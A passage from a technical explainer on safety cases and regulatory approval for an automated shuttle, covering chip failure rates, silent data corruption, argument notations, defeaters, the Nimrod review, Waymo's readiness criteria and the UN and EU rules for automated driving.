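| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

AI chips widely use BF16 because it works well for training. It keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, the other 16-bit floating-point format, so that it can cover a wider range of values. A developer who knows only that a chip uses "16-bit arithmetic" therefore can't predict whether the network will pass.

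The embedded test succeeded in the easy case, using a conventional processor and code compiled without optimisation. The lower-precision results came from a server. Valot and colleagues also measured the largest change over a sample of inputs, so a new input could produce a larger change. For the shuttle, the simplest safeguard is to run the detector's whole test set on the shuttle's own computer. Ashmore and Sharp recommend this where practical, and would also run some tests on every individual chip because manufacturing variations can affect timing.

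### What automotive certificates cover

In 2020 TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, assessed Nvidia's Xavier, a chip for automated vehicles that combines processor cores with AI accelerators. It found that the chip met ASIL C for random hardware faults and ASIL D for the avoidance of design errors. Calling Xavier an "ASIL D chip" would therefore omit its lower rating for random faults. Nvidia announced in January 2025 that its vehicle operating system, DriveOS 6.0, would conform to ASIL D once the certificate was issued, but an operating system's certificate doesn't raise the rating of the chip it runs on.

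The same year, Andes Technology announced that another inspection company, SGS-TÜV Saar, had certified its D45-SE processor to ASIL D, according to Andreasyan and colleagues. The D45-SE uses lockstep and error-correcting memory. It is a small general-purpose core, so it could run the shuttle's monitor but not its pedestrian detector.

The detector can therefore run on a fast chip with a lower grade, and the monitor on a small ASIL D processor with its own power supply. Suppose the fast chip has a failure rate of 2,000 FIT and detects only 90% of its failures, which leaves 200 FIT undetected, and the monitor fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent and the shuttle goes out of service after the monitor's first intervention, the combined rate is 0.2 FIT. This design works only for hazards that the monitor can handle.

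None of these certificates covers the detector's own mistakes, which would occur even on a perfect chip.

### Silent data corruption in data centres

Data-centre chips can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause is often a tiny manufacturing defect or wear that affects only certain calculations at certain temperatures. Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers but can't detect when an arithmetic unit adds two numbers wrongly.

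Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures for a large training run. Over 54 days, 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, and Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. The chips ran for about 21.2 million hours in total, so the rates are:

6 / 21.2 million hours ≈ 280 FIT for silent corruption

419 / 21.2 million hours ≈ 19,700 FIT for all unexpected interruptions

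With only six cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 600 FIT for silent corruption. The true rate could be even higher, because Meta could count only the errors it noticed. Even so, the estimate of 280 FIT is 28 times the ASIL D limit.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a more systematic search. The training system repeated about 0.25% of its steps for suspected corruption, and about 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. Converting this to FIT requires the number of chips and the length of a step. If 20,000 chips took ten seconds over each step, the rate would be about 2,700 FIT. That would be nearly ten times the figure for Llama 3, but a more systematic search would also find more errors, so the difference wouldn't show that Google's chips are worse.

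An average error rate can also hide how the errors are distributed. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. If one chip in 1,000 makes an error every hour and the rest make none, the average is a million FIT, a rate that describes none of the chips. FIT calculations assume that all chips of one type share the same low rate, so the remedy here is to find the defective chip. If each of the 20 shuttles used one chip of this type, the chance that at least one was defective would be about 2%, which is another reason to test every chip and repeat the tests in service.

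### Why a restart is enough for a training run

The Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Training systems regularly save their progress, so the operators could replace a faulty chip and continue from the last saved point. If each interruption wasted 15 minutes, the run would lose about 8% of its time. Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went into useful training.

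This response is adequate because pausing a training run injures nobody and the saved state doesn't change while the engineers work. A moving shuttle can't return to a saved state, because pedestrians keep walking while its computer restarts.

Corruption during training can still affect the shuttle if it damages the detector's weights. Testing the finished detector on the shuttle's own computer would catch serious damage, whatever caused it. Corruption during the test is a bigger problem because it could make a miss look like a success. The developer can guard against this by repeating the test on a different machine and comparing the results.

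### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want AI chips to help governments enforce rules about who may use them and for what. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed secure hardware for this purpose in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines a licence that a chip needs to keep working and a limit on which other chips it can connect to.

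Other proposals would have a chip prove where it is or what it is doing. It could prove its location by using a secret key to sign a random number sent by a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the signed reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The chip could prove what it is doing by signing a record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation.

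Much of a safety case carries over to such a chip. The developer still has to define what the mechanism must do, analyse how it could cause harm and verify the design. One hazard is that the chip shuts down a legitimate user, such as a hospital. Failure rates help quantify this hazard. If the licence-checking circuit wrongly disables a chip at a rate of 100 FIT, a data centre with 100,000 chips will lose about 88 of them a year. The mechanism should also be as small as possible, for the same reason as the shuttle's monitor.

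Failure rates don't measure how well the mechanism resists someone who wants to defeat it. Suppose a brief voltage drop at exactly the wrong moment makes the chip skip its licence check, and this happens by chance once in a billion hours, a rate of 1 FIT. An attacker who owns the chip can cause the voltage drop on purpose, try thousands of times an hour and publish the method. Two protections that rarely fail together by chance also provide less assurance against an attacker, who can work on defeating both.

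The TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. An attacker with these keys could forge proof that software was running in a protected environment, including one that used Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside the scope of their protections. That may be reasonable for a cloud company guarding its own building, but a chip that enforces rules against its owner has to withstand an attacker who can open the server.

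### Evaluating security

Security evaluators therefore assess how much effort a successful attack takes. Under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international scheme, the developer states what the product protects and against which threats. An independent laboratory then examines the design and tries to break the product's security. The evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A chip that can be broken with little time and expertise fails a demanding evaluation, even if the same fault would never occur by chance.

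Common Criteria's best-known grades, the evaluation assurance levels from 1 to 7, mainly describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A separate part of the evaluation grades resistance to attack, and smart-card chips often reach its highest grade. A buyer should check both this grade and the stated threats, because a certificate issued on the assumption that the chip stays in a locked room is little evidence that it can resist an attacker with physical access.

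FIPS 140-3, a narrower US standard, covers cryptographic modules, the parts that store secret keys and use them to sign or encrypt data. It has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs. At level 4, the module must detect attempts to get through its casing from any direction and respond by erasing its keys. Certification would suit the part of a governance chip that signs the chip's location. It wouldn't show that the chip measures its workload correctly or that the owner can't route work around it, so the whole mechanism needs an evaluation too.

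The weakness could also come from the manufacturer. Ashmore and Sharp discuss hardware Trojans, hidden circuits that someone adds during design or production. Complete control of the supply chain would prevent such tampering in theory, but they consider it impossible in practice. They suggest treating the chip as an untrusted "black box" when data must stay secret. That works for the shuttle, whose designers can put other protections around the chip, but it isn't enough on its own for a governance chip, because regulators need to trust what the chip reports.

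## Writing the safety case and testing its argument

The shuttle's developer now has hazard analyses, detector tests, track tests and hardware failure rates. The safety case connects them in an argument that other people can check, because none of them alone gives the town a reason to let the shuttles run.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the monitor misses at most one person in 1,000". Evidence is a test result or analysis that supports a claim, and the argument is the reason the evidence is enough. The context is where and when the claim applies. An assumption is something the developer relies on without proving it.

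Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. One common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026). In GSN, "goals" state claims, "strategies" explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and "solutions" point to the evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has main symbols only for the three elements in its name, so the developer has to write assumptions into the claims and arguments.

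The choice between the two notations matters less than what goes into the diagram. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that both show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Yan and colleagues reproduce a typical GSN example, in which a control system is acceptably safe because engineers have dealt with every identified hazard and developed the software to the right integrity level. One of its assumptions is "All hazards have been identified", which nobody can prove for a vehicle on a public road, so a reviewer would do well to read the assumptions first.

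### A fragment for the shuttle

Here is part of a safety case for the hazard that the shuttle does not stop for a person crossing the road.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | In every season, the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path at most 1.5×10⁻⁶ times per vehicle-hour |
| Context | The mapped route, within the operational design domain, where each shuttle has to brake for someone once every ten hours |
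| Argument | The shuttle fails to brake only if the main channel and the monitor both miss the person, or if the brakes do not respond |
| Claim 2 | The main channel misses at most one person in 100 |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Tests on 10,000 recorded crossings |
| Claim 3 | The monitor misses at most one person in 1,000 |
| Evidence for claim 3 | 3,000 emergency stops on a track without a failure |
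| Claim 4 | The brakes fail to respond at most once in a million demands |
| Evidence for claim 4 | The supplier's tests |
| Assumption | The two channels miss people independently |

The limit in claim 1 is three-quarters of the town's target, which leaves the rest for other kinds of collision. The calculation is:

0.1 per hour × (10⁻² × 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁶) = 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour

This is below the limit, and every claim has evidence, but before accepting the case a reviewer also needs to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Defeaters are often worded as clauses starting with "unless".

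**Heavy spray could blind both channels.** If 5% of the main channel's misses share a cause with a monitor failure, as assumed earlier, the shuttle fails to brake about 5.1×10⁻⁵ times per hour, more than 30 times the limit. The developer responds by giving the monitor a radar and its own power supply, and by having a separate team write its requirements. The developer also replaces the assumption of independence with a numerical claim. To stay within the limit, no more than 0.04% of the main channel's misses, or one in 2,500, can share a cause with a monitor failure. That is too rare to measure, so the evidence has to be an analysis of the design. The safety case is better because its weakest point is now explicit, but the doubt remains.

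**The tests may have included too few crossings at dusk.** In the earlier example, the main channel misses 0.5% of people in daylight and 5% at dusk, so it passes the test but misses 1.85% in winter, when 30% of crossings are at dusk. The shuttle then fails to brake 1.95×10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is over the limit. The developer retrains the detector until the main channel misses only 2% at dusk, which lowers the winter figure to 0.95%. The developer also splits claim 2 into separate claims for daylight and dusk. The new claims need new test crossings because the developer used the old ones to find the weakness.

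The shuttle needs 7 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it would hit someone who stepped out from behind a parked van 4 m ahead, even if both channels detected the person and the brakes worked perfectly. Claim 1 would still be true, because it concerns braking, but the town's target concerns collisions. The developer therefore rewrites claim 1 and adds another, that the shuttle slows to 15 km/h beside parked vehicles, a speed from which it can stop in about 2 m. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes such "scenario-based" criteria from "global" ones, which use statistics for the whole operation. The shuttle would still hit someone who stepped out 1 m ahead, and the case should state this as a remaining risk.

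All three repairs change the shuttle or its tests, so they cost much less if someone raises the defeaters early. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many car developers still write the safety case last. Loba and colleagues prefer Kelly's approach, in which the developer writes a preliminary version after the requirements review, an interim version after the initial design, and an operational version before the product enters service. Developers who leave the case until the end also tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have.

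### Prompts and indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, the safety case standard for self-driving vehicles, helps developers find such gaps with long lists of prompts, which are topics the case has to cover. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that went to a vote. A claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably must be supported by at least two measurements, the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections. A developer who reported only how often the shuttle misses people would therefore also have to report how often it brakes for objects that aren't there.

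UL 4600 gives the developer a lot of freedom over the top claim. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, as defined in the safety case. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which would prevent a developer from accepting 50 small risks that are too large together, but it doesn't set an acceptable total. Engineers in the multi-company study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no generally effective way to decide when an automated vehicle is safe enough. One engineer already used GSN and still found the top claim difficult, partly because it involves ethical and legal judgement.

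UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which show when a claim has become false. Each indicator is tied to a specific claim and compares a measurement with a threshold, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. Serious collisions would be a poor indicator for the shuttle, because a fleet that barely met its target would have only one every eight years.

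The monitor provides a faster indicator. The 20 shuttles brake for people about 500 times a month, so if the main channel misses one person in 100, the monitor should have to step in about five times a month. If the alarm threshold were ten interventions a month, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months at the claimed miss rate. If the miss rate rose to 1.85%, as in the dusk example, the indicator would reach its threshold in about 45% of months, so the developer would probably know within two months.

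An indicator can also fail. If the monitor stopped working, it would never intervene, and the main channel would appear perfect. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) proposes "meta-indicators" that check whether the indicators behave as expected. For the shuttle, a month without interventions should worry the developer, since it would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

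### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE that makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for arguments that are "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. The developer has to search thoroughly for defeaters and resolve each one by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. Developers can also write a "counter-case", an argument that the system is unsafe.

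Assurance 2.0 also restricts how an argument can move from one claim to the next. It allows five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "safe enough" into a number of failures per hour.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about the installed detector with one about the trained detector.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, as the fragment does with the two channels and the brakes.
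- **Calculation** combines numbers.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test or analysis.

A "side claim" justifies each step. Substituting the trained detector for the installed one needs a side claim that the two give the same results. A reviewer would then ask whether anyone had compared them on the shuttle's own computer.

Deciding how confident the reviewers should be at the end is harder. Suppose a case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each one. If their doubts are independent, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence and showed that these methods could give implausible results. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers can use probabilities, but a high score doesn't make up for an unanswered defeater. This seems right, because if the spray defeater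 were true, the shuttle would be unsafe however good the other evidence was.

Indefeasibility is still an ideal, since nobody can know that a search for defeaters has found them all. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, list residual doubt and confirmation bias among the approach's unsolved problems. They propose a checklist that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each phase of development. It should reduce omissions, but like any hazard analysis that starts from a list, it can miss what the list leaves out.

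Developers also lose track of defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, including who raised it, which component it affects, what risk remains and what should prompt a reassessment. In one example, unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The card for the shuttle's spray defeater might require engineers to reopen it if the radar supplier changes. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether other engineers find them useful.

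### GE Aerospace's runway case

The Overarching Properties approach rests on the three claims described earlier: intent (the behaviour is defined correctly), correctness (the product matches that definition) and innocuity (anything extra has no unacceptable effect). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system for the FAA. Most of the team work for GE Aerospace.

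The system steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues classed both a loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, which puts the system at level A.

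The argument for intent requires complete, verifiable requirements and training data that match the operating conditions. To show correctness, engineers test the network on data its developers have never seen, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer.

Nobody can identify the extra parts of a neural network, so Paul and colleagues replace the question about innocuity. Engineers instead list every way the network could contribute to a dangerous failure, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image, and show that a requirement deals with each one, either in the network's own software or in a later part of the system. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

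This lets engineers work on the property, but the property now depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove in a real environment.

The report sets out the structure of an argument but gives very little evidence for it. The premises are generic, and the team did not try to show that they hold for this system. The network came from earlier research and was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night.

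Some of the gaps would make good defeaters. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, so there is no evidence for the other two positions. If the three networks made the same mistake at night, their outputs would match and the system would give no warning. The one system-level requirement in the report covers the aircraft's angle to the centre line but not its distance from it, so an aircraft could meet the requirement while rolling along the runway's edge. Paul and colleagues describe their requirements as examples, but a review of intent should catch an omission like this.

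The report also leaves open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether complex data are representative and how to detect a network's failures in operation. Without a failure probability, nobody can compare the system with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The report is therefore a useful guide to what a level A case would have to prove, but it does not show that anyone can prove it yet.

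### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo has to make the same kind of decision for vehicles that carry passengers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria the company applies before approving a new version of its driving system.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
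| Driving behaviour | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users |
| Severe outcomes | High-severity situations; worst plausible severity of software bugs |
| Continuing control | Risk management; monitoring in the field |

The collision avoidance tests compare the system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. "Impeded progress" covers vehicles that stop or get stranded where they could delay or endanger others.

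The experts responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the company combines the results by judgement because it has no way to add all the risks into one number. A single event can still block a release, and has done so.

The board also decides how widely to use a new version. It can limit the total mileage, spread it between cities and introduce the version in stages. The shuttle's developer could do the same. Suppose an update unexpectedly raised the rate of serious collisions to ten times the target, or 2×10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected number of such collisions in the first month would be 0.1 if the full fleet ran the update, but 0.01 if only two shuttles did.

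The paper doesn't give the targets for the criteria, so readers can't tell from it how strict the criteria are, although other Waymo publications explain how the company sets targets for some of the methods. Favarò and colleagues think regulators and the industry will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measurements to use to combine the remaining risks. They also say the criteria are not sufficient on their own. Waymo's crash record is better evidence that its decisions have been sound so far, but that record comes from earlier versions, and the company itself decides whether a new version is ready.

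A separate team at Waymo writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had also audited its safety case programme. The auditors examined policy documents and interviewed staff to assess how Waymo manages and reviews its safety case. They confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. Such an audit can confirm that the right people approve a collision target and still not show that the target is low enough.

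### Patterns for vehicles that take instructions

Safety cases for vision-language-action models involve another kind of claim, because these models drive according to camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues analysed the driving system SimLingo and offer two GSN patterns for such models. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for a particular system's details.

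One pattern supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and divides this claim by driving situation, such as waiting at an intersection, overtaking or reversing. The other supports the claim that the vehicle accepts safe instructions. Both are necessary because a vehicle that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first claim but would never move. Yu and colleagues also extended the usual hazard analysis to include "safe events", since an instruction to reverse may be dangerous in one situation and harmless in another.

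Their example applies only to SimLingo in a simulator, and they leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. Ambiguous instructions are not rare. For example, a passenger who says "go after that bus" could mean "follow it" or "wait until it has gone". The procedure for completing the argument also has a weakness. The developer searches the system's documents for evidence to support each lowest-level claim, but is not required to look for evidence against it.

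### The Nimrod review

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly a search for supporting evidence can go. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

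BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. This account comes from the executive summary of the 2009 review, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The London Review of Books puts the cost of the safety case at more than £400,000. The 2009 review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

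The review traced the failure to an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts how this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it were documenting a conclusion they already believed. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because later modifications, including one for air-to-air refuelling, had added to the fire risk.

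### Does the format encourage bias?

Some critics think the problem goes beyond poor work. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. She thinks safety engineers are most useful when they try to show that the system is unsafe. The regulator may be affected too, because a reviewer who follows a well-written argument from the top starts from the developer's way of thinking.

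Rae and Ladkin (2014) discussed this last point on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin asked why confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem, doesn't affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. The 737 MAX was later certified with Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, even though the company had evidence against it. This weakens Ladkin's example, but it also shows that bias is not limited to safety cases.

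Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject other criticisms, such as the claim that developers always wait until the end to write the case. The Nimrod review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, rather than abolishing them.

The usual remedies are independent challenge and a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and the aircraft was still lost, so reviewers also need the time, skill and authority to reject a case. Searching for defeaters has a clearer advantage, because engineers can complete the task only by finding something wrong. But a team that wants approval can still list weak objections and rebut them all.

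There is little evidence that safety cases improve decisions. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. The debate over safety cases relies mainly on accidents, experience and opinion. Controlled experiments comparing reviewers' decisions with and without a safety case are hard to find.

Such an experiment could use a system with a planted flaw. Suppose half of reviewers would find the flaw from the test reports alone and 70% would find it with a safety case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 93 qualified reviewers in each group. A real case can run to hundreds of pages, so the effort required may explain why the evidence is so scarce. The argument for writing a safety case currently rests on what it makes visible, such as the shuttle's assumption of independence,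 rather than on measured results.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could reduce that cost. Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could produce moderately accurate safety cases. Moderate accuracy is not very reassuring, because a fluent argument with one false step may be harder to reject than an obviously bad one.

Reviewing is also slow, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that it takes considerable expertise. The study tested how well language models could check GSN cases against established review criteria. Most did fairly well, but people still had to refine the models' reviews. Gohar and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could identify known and new defeaters for two systems. All these studies used models much weaker than the best available in December 2026, so today's models would probably do better.

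Finding defeaters is the safest of these uses. If a model suggests a false defeater, an engineer wastes some time rejecting it, whereas a false argument that everyone accepts could put a dangerous shuttle on the road. It would be unwise to let the same model write and review the case, because a model that overlooked the effect of spray on both channels when writing might well overlook it again when reviewing.

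## Obtaining approval from an independent authority

Now that the shuttle developer's own engineers accept its safety case, someone outside the company usually has to decide whether the shuttles may carry passengers. Industries differ in who decides, what evidence that authority sees and whether it sees the evidence before the product goes on sale.

| Product | Who decides | Main evidence | When |
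|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The FAA, which delegates much of the checking to approved company staff | Analyses, ground tests and flight tests | Before service |
| European cars | A national approval authority, with help from a test organisation | Tests and documents | Before sale |
| US cars | The manufacturer | Its own tests and analyses | The authority acts after sale |
| European railways | A rail authority, after an independent assessor reports | The safety case and the assessor's report | Before service |
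| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | For most AI devices, comparison with an earlier device | Before sale |

### How the transport authorities work

An aircraft manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which rules apply to a design and how it will show compliance with each one. If the rules don't cover a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Designees, many of them the manufacturer's own employees, then do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that designees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

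Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the people who best understand a flight control computer usually work for the company that makes it. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA must now approve each employee who holds delegated powers. It also can't delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

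European car manufacturers choose which country to apply to for type approval. They pay a "technical service", often a commercial inspection company, to run or witness the tests, and other countries must then accept the result. Manufacturers therefore don't have to repeat the tests in every country, but they can also look for the most lenient authority. Since 2020, following the Volkswagen diesel scandal, the European Commission has had the power to check vehicles itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

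In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, tests a sample of models, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. New technology reaches the road quickly, but the regulator often learns of a problem only from a crash or a near miss. The federal standards also cover little of how a car drives, so a car could meet every standard and still drive badly. In May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

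Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company that makes a significant change to the railway must have an independent body, separate from the authority, assess how it has managed the risks. The company doesn't have to accept the assessor's conclusions, but it must justify and document every disagreement. For the shuttle, this record would show the authority where two informed parties disagree, which is a better starting point than a 400-page safety case.

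### What the UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and draft Regulation No. 185. They share a technical foundation but are written for different legal systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Both cover vehicles that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a person in others, as well as vehicles, like the shuttle, that never need a driver.

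The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail limits, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The authority therefore has to judge the manufacturer's safety case as well as check test results.

**Safety management system.** Part of the review concerns the company, not the vehicle. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS. Auditors of the shuttle's developer might ask who makes sure the software team learns about hazards known to the people training safety drivers, a job nobody at Uber had before the Tempe crash.

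The manufacturer must show that its simulator, test track and road trials produce results that the authority can trust. For example, if track tests show that a simulated shuttle brakes better than the real one, the authority should reject the simulator's near-miss results as evidence until the manufacturer has corrected the model.

The claims, arguments and evidence in the safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison isn't enough by itself and that regulators need objective criteria for measuring it. The manufacturer must also cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and the authority audits its analysis of them. An annex to the regulation lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to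 GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In May, the drafters considered counting animals as road users but postponed the decision after some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

**Confirmatory tests.** The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft GTR. But it can't run enough of them to measure safety. If it staged 30 emergency stops on a track, it would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one failure if the shuttle's monitor failed in 5% of such tests, but only a 26% chance if the monitor failed in 1%.

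A few tests are more useful for checking the developer's claims. If the monitor fails only once in 1,000 demands, the chance of seeing a failure in 30 tests is about 3%. A single failure would give the authority good reason to doubt the claim and ask how the developer chose its 3,000 track tests. The authority should choose the test conditions itself and keep them secret until the day of the test, so that the system can't be designed to recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test cycle.

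After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical events, report other significant ones and send regular summaries. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data.

### When the rules take effect

Despite the vote in June, Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the six-month objection period that the United Nations opened on 30 July has to pass first. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185. A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from the date it takes effect.

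The countries in the 1998 agreement established GTR No. 26 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It places no duty on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start that process, and that any country deciding not to adopt the regulation must give its reasons in writing.

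Manufacturers could apply for approval under Regulation 185 before authorities have agreed how to interpret it, since the forum won't vote on the accompanying guidance until March 2027. Two early applicants might face different questions in different countries. Mutual recognition makes this more serious. When Switzerland asked in January whether an authority that receives another country's approval also has the powers that the draft gives to approval authorities, the British representative replied that only the authority that grants the approval has them.

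The drafting group expects at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) notes that urban shuttles may eventually need their own vehicle category. The example fleet's second generation of vehicles might therefore have to meet different requirements.

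### Rules in Europe, Britain, China and the United States

The EU has had an approval scheme for driverless vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles on a predefined route, vehicles in a predefined area and automated valet parking, so the shuttle would qualify. An approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's documents and tests. Approval covers the vehicle's design and does not entitle anyone to run a service, because member states can still regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport.

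Under this small-series scheme, no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type can be registered a year. In March 2026 the European Commission said it was appropriate to start lifting the limit with valet parking, and added technical requirements for valet parking systems. A parking system must avoid colliding with anyone in or crossing its path in the direction of travel. This is stricter than the rule for streets, but more realistic in a car park, where vehicles move slowly. The approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest person the system can detect and react to. An assessor should check that this minimum size is small enough to include a crawling toddler.

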